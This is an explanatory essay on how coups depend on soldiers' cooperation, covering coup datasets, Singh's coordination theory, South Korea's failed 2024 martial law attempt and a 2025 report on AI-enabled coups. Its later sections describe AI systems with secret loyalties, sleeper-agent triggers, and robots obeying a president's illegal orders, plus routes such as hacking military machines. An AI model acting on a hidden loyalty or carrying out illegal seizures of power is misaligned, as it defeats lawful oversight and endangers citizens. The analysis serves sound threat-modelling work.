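# Military automation and coups: how autonomous weapons and AI cyber-offence could change who is able to seize power

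## What a coup needs from soldiers

A coup d'état, or coup, is an illegal attempt by people inside the state, usually soldiers, to take control of the government by force or the threat of it. The plotters have always depended on others, because some soldiers must carry out their orders and far more must stay out of the way. The required cooperation for a seizure of power consists of the people who must obey or choose not to intervene for it to succeed. Their reluctance has limited what plotters and rulers can do for as long as armies have been made up of people.

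Armed forces are now buying machines that do part of a soldier's work, and AI systems have begun to carry out cyber-attacks with little human help. Both could change whose help a coup plotter needs. The size of that change depends on how coups work when only humans take part.

### Coups, self-coups and their neighbours

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup as an "illegal and overt" attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the country's chief executive. Because the perpetrators must already work for the state, the definition excludes revolutions by the mass of the population, civil wars involving large groups with no tie to the government, and foreign invasions such as the one in which Tanzania toppled Idi Amin of Uganda in 1979. Foreign backing doesn't disqualify a coup. The CIA supported the 1953 overthrow in Iran,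 which counts as a coup because Iranians carried it out. When some police in Nepal revolted over their food rations, it was only a mutiny because they never challenged the prime minister. The definition also excludes plots and rumours, partly because governments sometimes invent them to justify a crackdown.

The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. Most coup attempts are bloodless, but some lead to war. The conflict that followed Sudan's 2021 coup has driven more than 15 million people from their homes, according to the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2026).

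A self-coup, or autogolpe, is an illegal seizure of further power by a leader already in office, for example by using troops to shut the legislature. Powell and Thyne removed 52 such events from their list because nobody was trying to unseat the leader. A self-coup can also happen gradually. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher Tom Davidson cites Venezuela, where the executive weakened the checks on its power over many years, with no single decisive break.

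An officer plotting a coup against a president has to get troops to turn on their lawful commander. In a self-coup, the lawful commander gives the order himself, so soldiers help just by obeying, and the plan fails only if enough of them refuse or stall.

### How often coups happen and succeed

Powell and Thyne built their dataset by merging 14 earlier lists, which together held 2,141 possible coups, and checking the doubtful ones against newspaper archives. They removed hundreds of events that were rebel offensives, street protests or plots that never got beyond talk, or for which they could find no evidence. That left 457 attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7 per cent) succeeded. They count a coup as successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days. They concede that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it settles awkward cases such as the Soviet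 coup of August 1991, whose leaders deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days before the coup collapsed.

Africa had 169 of the attempts, the Americas 145, the Middle East 72, Asia 59 and Europe 12. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and then declined, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. The success rate rose at the end of the period, with 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 onwards succeeding.

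The success rate of one in two covers only attempts that reached open action. Plotters who expected to fail often never moved, and the police arrested others before they could act, so the rate is a poor guide to an average conspiracy's chances.

The totals have grown since. *Coups and regimes*, an online study that uses the same dataset, gives 491 attempts and 245 successes, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival* dates those successes to between 1950 and 2024. Attempts occurred in about 4 per cent of more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year). The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which counts differently, lists 472 realised coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The Powell and Thyne figures are about to change again. On 29 August 2026, Powell provisionally added an attempt in Niger to the project's data page and announced "substantial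 revisions" for the following weeks.

Niger's coup is one of a cluster in Africa since 2020. The magazine ADF lists coups in Burkina Faso, Chad, Gabon, Guinea, Mali, Niger and Sudan, followed by Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025. It also lists failed attempts in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2024 and Benin in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations counts eleven successful takeovers in Africa over the period, including palace coups, while a December 2025 tally in The Standard's *Africa coups* gives ten. These counts cover only Africa, so they exclude the Myanmar army's coup of February 2021.

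### Why officers join

A colonel with a battalion outside the capital might hear on the radio that the army has removed the president. Whatever he thinks of the president, he has an urgent problem, because backing the losing side is extremely dangerous and he does not know what the other colonels are doing.

That problem is central to the theory that the political scientist Naunihal Singh presents in *Seizing Power*. He based it on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Lawfare's review of the book describes three models of a coup. The first treats it as a battle, which the stronger side wins, and the second as an election, in which soldiers back the side they prefer. Singh favours the third, a coordination game, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose.

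*#Reviewing Seizing Power*, in The Strategy Bridge, explains that Singh's version is the battle of the sexes, a standard game in game theory. In a case with two commanders, the first wants the coup to succeed and the second wants the government to survive, but both would accept either result to avoid a fight between their own units. Suppose, for illustration, that each scores 2 if both end up on his preferred side, 1 if both end up on the other side, and 0 if they split. There are two stable outcomes, both commanders loyal or both in revolt, because a commander who switched sides alone would score 0.

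Let *p* be the probability the loyal commander assigns to his colleague joining the coup. Joining is worth *p* to him and staying loyal is worth 2(1 − *p*), so he does better to join once *p* passes two-thirds, even though he dislikes the coup. By the same arithmetic, the discontented commander stays loyal as long as he thinks the chance of his colleague joining is below one-third. Each commander's preferences set his threshold, but his expectations about his colleague can lead him to act against those preferences.

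An unpopular government can survive for years because each officer expects the others to enforce its orders and so enforces them too, which makes the expectation correct. Plotters have to replace that shared belief with another one, quickly and in front of everyone at once. A private message is not enough, because an officer who receives it cannot tell whether his colleagues have also heard and believed it. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh draws here on Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

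This is why coup-makers have cared so much about radio and television stations. Singh's original point, according to the review in War on the Rocks, is that broadcasting speeches about the justice of the cause achieves little, while broadcasting the claim that the coup has already won and has the support of the important commanders can be self-fulfilling. Singh calls this "making a fact". Seizing a well-known building adds to the impression that the coup has won. So does silence, because officers who hear no one object conclude that no one means to resist, which gives them a reason to stay silent too.

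*Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) reports that high-ranking officers form the largest group among the leaders of coups from 1950 to 2020. Singh found that coups led by senior generals also succeed more often than those led by middling or junior officers. His theory can explain this, since people believe a chief of staff who claims the army's support. But a general also commands more troops than a captain does, so the same pattern would appear if coups were simply battles. Singh's interviews are stronger evidence for the theory, because participants could describe what they believed about other units at the time. His most detailed cases come from Ghana, and he also devotes a chapter to the Soviet coup of 1991.

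Grievances help explain why soldiers rebel at all. On the night of 28 August 2026, soldiers in Niger attacked the main air base in the capital, Niamey, and exchanged fire with loyal troops near the presidential palace. Many of the attackers had come from the regions where jihadist groups were killing the most soldiers. Salah Ben Hammou, a scholar of coups, argues in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that the ruling junta had created its own opponents by making junior officers bear the burden of a failing war while giving them little say in how the army fought it. A year earlier, soldiers at a garrison in Termit had mutinied over living conditions and supplies and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate.

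Anger of that kind can lead soldiers to take up arms, but it does not convince other battalions that the rebels will win. State media spoke of "hundreds of disaffected soldiers", according to The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026). The rebels also attacked the state broadcaster, which went off the air for a little over an hour, allAfrica's *Au pays* reports. But they issued no political demands, as allAfrica's *Le putsch militaire et les accusations portées contre les « puissances étrangères »* (2026) noted, and nobody announced a new government. On Singh's account, that was a serious failure because undecided officers heard nothing to make them expect a rebel victory.

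The government ended the mutiny by force. The rebels outnumbered the presidential guard sent against them and held the base for hours, until Russia's Africa Corps joined in with ground and air support. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) puts the corps at only 200 to 300 people in the whole country. Russia's ambassador said its intervention had been particularly important, and although he had an interest in saying so, several independent analysts gave a similar account. Unlike the Nigerien officers, the Russians could fight for the government without first working out which side the rest of the army would take.

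Rulers try to protect themselves from their own armies by promoting loyalists, splitting their forces and setting up rival ones, which is known as coup-proofing. De Bruin (2020), in *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, studied counterbalancing, her term for building up presidential guards, militarised police or militias beside the regular army. Coups against rulers who do this succeed less often. An earlier article of hers, which Hamilton College summarises, drew on 16 case studies and found that this is mainly because counterbalancing gives some soldiers a reason to resist. In Singh's terms, a plotter can no longer plausibly claim that every armed unit is with him. But regular soldiers resent the favoured units, and their resentment can provoke new coup attempts. This is part of an older dilemma for rulers, who need a guard strong enough to protect them but risk being overthrown by it.

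### How few soldiers a coup has needed

If expectations matter so much, a very small force can start a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) takes three examples from De Bruin's book: 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba in Gabon, 60 deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. In a passage that opens The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin writes that plotters who have arranged enough in advance can take power by announcement, without any visible movement of troops.

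Davidson and colleagues date the Gabon coup to 1963, but histories of the country place it in February 1964 and report that French troops flew in and restored President M'Ba within about two days. The coup therefore failed under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule. It shows how few men can take a capital, but it is poor evidence of how many are needed to keep one. Gabon's own army did nothing to save the president, and France's decision to intervene determined the outcome. The 2025 coup in Benin also failed after regional forces and the Nigerian air force intervened. The cooperation a coup requires in a small state can therefore include that of the state's foreign protectors.

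With that reservation, the three cases support the same conclusion. In Ghana, ten men did not have to defeat the army, because it did not fight them as one body. Thousands of other soldiers did nothing, which mattered at least as much as what the ten did. Davidson and colleagues list reasons why troops stand aside: fear of bloodshed, intimidation of key people, political pressure, a belief that the public supports the coup, inertia, or confusion that lasts until it is too late. Most of these have little to do with whether the troops approve of the coup. Davidson told AXRP that a tenth of an army might prevail even if most of the other soldiers backed the incumbent, as long as those soldiers did not know how many others agreed with them.

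Plotters who cannot get soldiers to stand aside fail, even if they hold high office. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried to take power in 1962 and lost because he could not win support throughout the military. Plotters who succeed still need cooperation afterwards, because somebody has to collect taxes and run the ports. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because discontent was so widespread.

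The same logic favours the government in stable democracies. Davidson and colleagues say military coups are rare there because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An officer who proposed a coup would expect his colleagues to report him, and they would expect the same of each other. Coups are more common in countries that mix democracy and autocracy, where an officer may have seen one succeed. The protection is weaker against a leader already in office. Davidson points to Hungary and Venezuela, where elected governments gradually dismantled the checks on their power, and few of the steps required soldiers to do anything openly illegal.

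### From remote control to autonomy

All of this assumes that a person operates every weapon. Uncrewed weapons rely on human operators to varying degrees. A human steers and fires a remotely operated weapon from a distance, as a drone pilot does using a video feed. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Many systems fall between the two, and a single drone can change its level of autonomy during a flight.

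| Level | What the human does | What the machine does | Whose refusal can stop an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operation | Steers and fires | Relays pictures and responds to the controls | The operator's |
| Assisted operation | Chooses the target | Steers itself for part of the way, for example the final approach | The operator's, until the handover |
| Human approval | Confirms or rejects each target | Finds and proposes targets | The approver's |
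| Human supervision | Watches and can call off an attack | Selects and attacks targets | The supervisor's, if he acts in time |
| No human after launch | Activates the weapon and sets its limits | Selects and attacks targets | That of whoever activates it |

The two bottom rows are autonomous weapons as defined above. Further down the table, people have fewer chances to refuse, and those chances come earlier. A drone pilot ordered to fire on a crowd outside parliament can refuse at the last second, and a hundred pilots would each have to make that choice separately. An officer who activates a hundred autonomous drones decides only once, perhaps before any crowd has gathered.

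Such weapons might fairly easily replace the active few, the ten men in Ghana or the sixty in Dahomey. It is harder to predict the effect of replacing the soldiers who stayed in barracks. Those soldiers held back out of fear, doubt or habit, which machines don't have, so a plotter could not bluff the machines with a radio broadcast and a president could not count on their reluctance to shoot. Their behaviour in a crisis would depend on whose orders their software accepts and on how their designers meant them to act when two commanders disagree. Davidson argued on the AXRP podcast that a plotter would need only about 10 per cent of an automated force, as long as the other 90 per cent defaulted to doing nothing in a constitutional crisis.

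People would still have to build, arm and repair the machines, and run the country after the coup. Which parts of the cooperation a coup requires could machines replace?

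## South Korea, December 2024: soldiers who held back

A failed seizure of power helps answer this, because investigators afterwards work out who obeyed, who stalled and how much time each delay added. In an attempted self-coup on the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, the country's parliament.

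South Korea's constitution allows a president to declare martial law in a war or similar emergency, but he must lift it if a majority of all the Assembly's members demand it. That majority is 151 of the 300 members, and the opposition already held more seats than that. Yoon therefore had to act quickly to keep lawmakers out of the chamber, or remove them from it, before they could vote.

### The night of 3–4 December

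Two days earlier, the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had telephoned Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, head of the Army Special Warfare Command, and told him to secure six places. Kwak later listed them to a parliamentary committee as the Assembly, three election commission offices, the headquarters of the opposition Democratic Party and a polling company (The Asia Business Daily, *Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee*). He did not warn his brigade commanders because he thought discussing the order could cause them problems. Prosecutors said that a few hours before the declaration, Yoon told the national police commissioner, Cho Ji-ho, and the Seoul police chief, Kim Bong-sik, to send officers to the Assembly (The Korea Times, 2025).

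Yoon went on television at 22:27. The leaders of both main parties, including his own, immediately opposed him, and lawmakers set off for the Assembly. About 1,900 police officers blocked the way in, according to ICONnect, the blog of the *International Journal of Constitutional Law*. They let some lawmakers through but at other times shut the gates completely. The Asia Business Daily's *Political Turmoil in Korea on the 11th* describes members, including the Speaker, climbing the walls. At 23:25 the head of the army, Park An-su, became martial law commander. A decree then banned the activities of parliament and the political parties.

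Special forces arrived by helicopter at 23:40, according to *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025). Prosecutors found that Kwak had dispatched 197 soldiers from the 707th Special Mission Unit and 269 from the 1st Airborne Special Forces Brigade, The Asia Business Daily reports. Prosecutors put the total for the Assembly and the election commission at more than 4,700 soldiers and police, the same newspaper reported after the defence minister's indictment.

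Some soldiers broke windows and entered the main building. The helicopters took off again at 00:16 to collect reinforcements, according to the radio transcript that Kang and Kim reconstructed for the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun in *On the day martial law was declared* (2026). Kwak recalled that Yoon called him for the second time between 00:30 and 00:40. The Constitutional Court later found that Yoon had told Kwak and others that the lawmakers seemed to lack a quorum, and had told them to break down the doors and drag everyone out. JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025) reports that Yoon denied giving such an order when a judge questioned him.

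Kwak called the commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Brigadier General Lee Sang-hyun, between 00:50 and 01:00. In The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*, Lee recalls Kwak saying that the president wanted the door broken down and the lawmakers dragged out, and that the soldiers should cut the electricity if necessary. At about 01:02 the Assembly voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. The reinforcements landed at 01:14, and their helicopter left three minutes later as reporters crowded round it.

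The crisis continued after the vote. Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration* reports an officer's testimony that he overheard Yoon tell the head of the Capital Defense Command, Lee Jin-woo, to keep trying to get inside even if the motion passed, since he could declare martial law two or three more times. The Asia Business Daily's *Generals Involved in Martial Law Whose Testimonies Contradict Each Other* reports that lawmakers later asked Park why he had checked at 2 a.m. for more troops to deploy, and that he denied having done so. The troops withdrew in the early hours, and the cabinet lifted martial law about six hours after Yoon had declared it.

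### Where the orders slowed down

Colonel Kim Moon-sang caused the first delay. The helicopters needed his approval to enter Seoul's airspace, and he refused it three times, starting at 22:46, because he could not get a clear reason for the flights. Won, a law professor at Seoul National University, estimates that this delayed them by 40 minutes. The radio transcript supports a smaller figure. The helicopters had to hold for 12 minutes, from 22:59 to 23:11, and were cleared 25 minutes after the first refusal.

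Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command had orders to bring lawmakers out of the Assembly. Won writes that Cho told his troops to wait for instructions and not to cross the Seogang Bridge, which leads to the island where the Assembly stands. Special prosecutors have since indicted him for helping to deploy other troops to the Assembly that night, and The Asia Business Daily reports that they do not consider his conduct a refusal of orders. Both accounts could be true if he sent one group of soldiers and held back another.

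Kwak passed the minister's demands on to his field commanders, but he added that he was at his wit's end and that they should assess the situation, according to The Korea Times (2024). They could have heard that as pressure or as permission to use their own judgement. Another officer, Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki, did little to follow his orders to drag lawmakers out and disperse the crowd. He later testified that a soldier owes obedience only when the mission is to defend the nation and its people.

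Inside the building, elite soldiers avoided physical confrontation and walked when they could have run, according to *It Is President Yoon Who Must Face the Reality of Martial Law*, a column in The Asia Business Daily. Parliamentary aides slowed them further. *Chief Park Taejin Stands Against Martial Law Troops at the National Assembly*, from the same newspaper, describes the aides using a fire extinguisher against soldiers with a crowbar. The soldiers carried weapons but, Won notes, never fired at the crowd.

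At the gates, the Seoul police chief let lawmakers in for a time before closing the entrances again. The national commissioner ordered a complete blockade after six calls from Yoon, but according to Won, he did not act on orders to arrest lawmakers or to locate the people on a list of politicians, journalists and judges. The deputy head of the intelligence service, Hong Jang-won, also declined to help with the arrests.

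Military lawyers also objected when the Defense Counterintelligence Command ordered troops to seize the election commission's servers. The command's legal director and all six of her colleagues said that the search would be unlawful. The troops took no servers. A lawmaker quoted in The Korea Times (2024) attributed this to passive resistance and described an officer who turned back at a motorway rest stop because he thought his orders were illegal. The army's 1st Corps sent no troops after its legal director made a similar objection, although other corps did send troops.

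Many of these witnesses had a motive to exaggerate their reluctance, because prosecutors were deciding whom to charge. Yeo In-hyung, the head of the Counterintelligence Command, who had ordered the seizure of the servers, also said that his command had acted passively, as The Asia Business Daily's *Former Female Counterintelligence Commander* reports. The same newspaper's *Airborne Brigade Commander Testifies "Yoon Ordered Lawmakers Dragged Out"* reports that Yoon's side suggested in court that Lee Sang-hyun had changed his story to avoid punishment, which Lee angrily denied. The soldiers' actions are easier to establish than their motives. The helicopters waited, the troops at the bridge stopped and nobody dragged the lawmakers out.

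Even so, open refusal was rare among the force of 4,700. The Ministry of National Defense later honoured 15 service members for refusing or delaying unlawful orders, according to Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025).

### What the courts decided

The Constitutional Court's eight sitting justices unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. According to the English translation in *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, the court credited the Assembly's quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who were "passive" in carrying out their duties. The justices said this did not make Yoon's violations less serious. Yoon had argued that he meant martial law only as a warning to the opposition, but Hong notes in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that the court refused to recognise any such category of martial law.

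A criminal court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment on 19 February 2026 for leading an insurrection. Financial News (2026) quotes the court's finding that he intended to paralyse the Assembly "for a considerable period". In the same trial the defence minister received 30 years, the national police commissioner 12 and the Seoul police chief 10, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. The two police chiefs received these sentences despite their partial restraint. The judges acquitted two other defendants because the evidence did not show that they knew of the plan's purpose and agreed to it.

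Both sides appealed. Prosecutors are again seeking the death penalty, and the appeal court plans to rule on 26 January 2027 (UA.News, *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*). Appeal judges have shortened several related sentences. They cut the former justice minister's from 25 years to nine (The Korea Times, *Appeals court slashes ex-justice minister's sentence to 9 years over martial law*, 2026). Former prime minister Han Duck-soo first received 23 years (JURIST, *Former South Korea PM sentenced to 23 years*), but by October 2026 ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026) gave his sentence as 15.

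Yoon's only final sentence for the affair so far is seven years in prison, which the Supreme Court upheld in July 2026. His offences included denying cabinet members their right to deliberate and using presidential security forces to resist arrest (Los Angeles Times, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026).

Yoon was also convicted of sending drones into North Korea in 2024, before the soldiers were deployed. On 4 December 2026 an appeal court reduced his sentence for this from 30 years to 23. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports the court's finding that he wanted to provoke the North to create a pretext for martial law. His lawyers said the flights were a response to the North's launches of balloons carrying rubbish. The defendants included the former head of the Drone Operations Command,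 so even this uncrewed operation had involved a military commander.

### Why the attempt failed

The Assembly voted 155 minutes after Yoon's broadcast and 82 minutes after the first helicopters landed. Colonel Kim's refusals account for a fairly small part of the 155 minutes. The soldiers' conduct at the Assembly after the first landing mattered more.

The soldiers achieved so little partly because their orders changed late. Kwak's mission had been to secure buildings, and the defence minister pressed him harder once it was clear that lawmakers might vote. The order to drag the lawmakers out reached Brigadier General Lee at most 12 minutes before the vote. Even an eager brigade might not have cleared the chamber in time. The trial judges also said the plan was not very sophisticated. The helicopter crews were so badly prepared that one forgot its flight log.

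The planning was poor partly because the operation needed human cooperation. Kwak could not rehearse it with his brigade commanders without telling them about it, and anyone he told might have objected or reported him. His secrecy prevented early refusals, but it left officers confused and improvising on the night.

Other accounts give more of the credit to civilians. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* argues that people who stood in front of armoured vehicles gave the Assembly the time it needed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea* credits citizens, lawmakers and the courts. The crowd could not hold every vehicle for long. Police arrived in force and cleared a path for one of them, according to ABC News' *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance*.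 But the crowd helped lawmakers get past the police, and while it was there, soldiers could not use much force without hurting civilians. The soldiers' reluctance and the crowd's resistance therefore reinforced each other, so it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

Singh's coordination theory, in which officers act on what they expect their colleagues to do, fits the later part of the night best. Yoon could broadcast his declaration, which coup plotters usually have to fight to do, but his own party's leader contradicted him at once, so officers had little reason to think that everyone would obey. One department head in the Counterintelligence Command withdrew his people from a joint task force immediately after the vote, without first telling his commander. The theory explains less about Colonel Kim, who first refused clearance because he wanted to know the purpose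 of the flight. That was 19 minutes after the declaration, when nobody could know who would win.

The Soviet coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991 helps test these explanations, because its leaders had far more time. They planned to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, two days after announcing their takeover. Tens of thousands of people surrounded the building. Officers of the KGB's Alpha group, a special unit that was to take part in the assault, examined the building and concluded that an attack would cause a massacre. The unit did not attack, and the army withdrew its troops from the city the next day. As in Seoul, participants later disagreed about who had refused and how openly. But the Soviet plotters had time to plan an assault and still could not get their forces to carry it out, which suggests that haste alone does not explain why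 soldiers hold back in front of a crowd.

### The same night with machines

Suppose Yoon had sent machines that could guard gates, enter a building and force people out, and that would obey any order the defence minister issued in the president's name. This assumes very capable machines, because even trained soldiers find it difficult to remove struggling people from a chamber without killing them.

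| Stage | What slowed it in 2024 | With obedient machines |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Kwak kept his brigade commanders in the dark | Fewer officers to brief, but technicians would need some notice |
| Airspace | A colonel refused clearance | The delay remains if a person still grants clearance and the aircraft respect it |
| Gates and walls | Police let some lawmakers in and others climbed over | Most of the gaps could close |
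| Seogang Bridge | A colonel told his troops to wait | The delay remains only if the machines need his order |
| Inside the building | Soldiers moved slowly and avoided force | The soldiers' reluctance disappears, but the aides' barricades do not |
| Streets | People blocked vehicles | Depends on whether the machines stop for people |
| After the vote | Troops withdrew and the cabinet lifted martial law | Depends on whose orders the machines accept |

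How police guarded the gates may have mattered most, because the motion would have failed if 40 of the 190 lawmakers had not got in. A police officer can choose to let a member of parliament climb a wall, but a machine on guard would let him in only if it failed to detect him or if someone had programmed it to let lawmakers pass.

Without the 12-minute hold, and with everything else unchanged, the reinforcements would have landed at about 01:02, as the Assembly was voting. Their helicopter had also spent 11 minutes on the ground at their base while its crew asked why the soldiers were not boarding. The transcript does not show whether those soldiers were reluctant or confused. Machines would not have been reluctant, but they might have broken down or needed loading.

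Commanders could still have refused. Colonel Kim at air control and Colonel Cho at the bridge could each stop an operation without relying on their soldiers to refuse, because they had the authority to make others wait. Automation would remove that authority only if the minister could send orders directly to the machines. The military lawyers would then lose their influence too, because their objections worked by persuading commanders.

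Machines would also need more precise orders. Lee Jin-woo, the head of the Capital Defense Command, testified that Yoon had told him to break down the door and drag people out, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Former Capital Defense Commander Jinwoo Lee*. Lee thought this was "not normal", but he doubted that Yoon had used the word "lawmaker". An officer can use such vagueness as a reason to do nothing. Somebody has to specify whom a machine should remove and how much force it may use, and that person could refuse or leave a record that a court might later read.

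Nobody knows how much force Yoon would have told autonomous weapons to use. According to The Korea Times (2024), prosecutors alleged in the indictment that he told Lee troops could shoot if necessary to get into the Assembly, while his lawyer called their report one-sided. The trial judges found that there had been efforts to restrict live ammunition. Machines might have made it easier for Yoon to order violence, because he would not have had to persuade anyone to commit it. They might also have deterred him, because he would plainly have been responsible for every death.

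If the military vehicles had been automated, the crowd's ability to stop them would have depended on their design. People who lay down in front of a bus were relying on its driver not to run them over. An automated vehicle might also stop, because engineers can build it to avoid pedestrians. But a commander who could switch that feature off would no longer need a driver willing to run people over.

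The legislature and the courts would still have existed, but both depend on people to enforce their decisions. In 1952 a South Korean president ignored the Assembly's resolution to lift martial law, according to ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*. In January 2025 Yoon used his security service to hold off investigators, who eventually arrested him. Armed machines around his residence could have made that arrest much more dangerous, unless they were built to follow a court's orders over the president's.

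It is also uncertain how everyone else would have reacted to armed machines. Machines at the gates might have kept more lawmakers at home, or they might have drawn a larger crowd and turned other army units against the president. Yoon also planned for human soldiers, and would probably have planned differently with machines. Imagining the same events with machines in place of the soldiers can therefore show which delays depended on the soldiers, but not whether Yoon would have succeeded.

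## The 2025 report on AI-enabled coups: the argument and its critics

The machines imagined in Seoul had to be able to do the work and willing to obey the president. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues argued that advanced AI could meet both conditions, which would let a very small group, or even one person, take over a state, including an established democracy whose soldiers would refuse to help. Forethought, the research institute where Davidson works, published their report.

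*Near-Term Risk*, a 2013 forum post, had already warned that drones would obey a tyrant whom human soldiers might turn against. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) argued that military AI could let a small group rule by force without citizen soldiers, though Hibbard thought an AI designed around human values would be unlikely to stage a coup for such a group.

### What the argument assumes

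Even a dictator relies on soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out his policies and workers to keep the economy running. Each group can hold him back by refusing to cooperate. Advanced AI could do the work of all three, and Davidson and colleagues expect very few people to control whom it obeys. If they are right, one of those people could obtain the labour for a coup without persuading anyone to join it.

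*AI-Enabled Coups* assumes AI that surpasses the top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, including weapons development, control of military systems, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber-attack. It acknowledges that this was far beyond the AI of early 2025. It notes that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years, but also cites a 2023 survey of experts whose median estimates ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on the definition.

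They also assume that such AI would be plentiful. Estimates of the computation a human brain performs range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and they expected the largest AI company to have about 10²³ available by 2030. That would be enough to run the equivalent of between one million and ten billion people, if AI can match a person without using more computation than a brain does. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs. These AI workers could also run all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American works about 1,800.

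Most of the argument also depends on machines that can do physical work, because a million extra planners cannot hold a gate or clear a parliamentary chamber. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. They add that robots will need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

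"AI-Enabled Coups" argues that a coup could succeed with only part of an army automated if the remaining soldiers stood aside, as soldiers did in Dahomey and Ghana. It also predicts that competition between states will push armies to automate despite the risk.

### Whom the AI would serve

Davidson and colleagues identify three conditions that would make a coup more likely. One is singular loyalty, in which an AI system is openly designed to obey one person or small group above law and institutions. This could arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of their scenarios, tension with a rival power leads an army to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The president insists that the robots follow his orders, since he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, but give no clear guidance on which comes first. The robots then carry out some of his illegal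 orders.

A president can make a reasonable case for demanding this obedience, because soldiers are supposed to follow lawful commands and presidents usually head the armed forces. Davidson told AXRP that he was not confident American law would forbid a robot army loyal to the president. He thinks such an army would violate the spirit of the Constitution, which divides control of the military, but its framers did not have robots in mind.

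Designing the machines to obey the law instead would not fully solve the problem. They would still need some way to determine what the law is when the president and the courts disagree. They might also have less information about events than a human officer does, which would make them easier to deceive. Davidson and colleagues warn that if the machines were trained to follow the letter of the law, a plotter might find a loophole that no human officer would take seriously.

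Another condition is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition built into an AI system to serve someone other than its official users. The report compares such a system to a spy. It considers the leaders of AI companies the people most likely to create one, because a president can often demand obedience openly. The report's main concern is that if a company's internal AI systems were secretly loyal to its chief executive and also designed the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on until it reached systems that the army uses.

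In 2025, "AI-Enabled Coups" argued that it would be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system unnoticed, because doing so would take a great deal of technical work. Researchers had already built "sleeper agents", experimental models that behave normally until a trigger appears. But a model with one hidden reaction is much simpler than one that flexibly pursues its master's interests in situations nobody foresaw. The report expects the task to become easier once AI systems do most AI research, since fewer people would be around to notice.

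The remaining condition is exclusive access, which means that only a few people can use the strongest AI capabilities. Rising costs could reduce the number of companies at the frontier, and a government might merge those left into a single project for security reasons. Access could also narrow within each company. Many researchers now need the best models to do their jobs, but if a company automated those jobs, it could limit access to its executives.

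Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) raise a related concern in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They expect companies to use their most capable systems internally first and to keep some in-house permanently, so outsiders might not notice a company accumulating power. They acknowledge that the public knows little about how companies already use AI internally, so this part of the argument rests more on incentives than on observed behaviour.

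The three conditions can reinforce one another, but they are not equally important. Davidson told AXRP that a president with singularly loyal machines throughout the army might need nothing else, because the strategy would be obvious. He was much less sure that exclusive access would be enough on its own, and thought it would mainly help someone obtain loyal machines. A plot based on singular loyalty therefore depends less on superhuman planning than the others do, but it requires an army to have bought and deployed the machines.

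### Four routes to military force

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways in which someone could gain control of enough automated force for a coup.

| Route | Who could use it | What must already be true | Must the state have deployed autonomous forces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | A head of state or senior commander | The machines put one person's orders above the law, or have no clear rule for when the two conflict | Yes |
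| Secret loyalties | Most likely the leaders of an AI company, but possibly an official or a foreign state | Military machines have a hidden loyalty that inspectors missed | Yes |
| Hacking | Anyone with a large lead in AI cyber-offence, which could include a president | The attacker can break into many machines before defenders can secure them | Yes |
| Rapid, secret build-up | The leaders of an AI company, a head of state or a senior military official | AI can design weapons and run factories with hardly any staff, and nobody intervenes in time | No |

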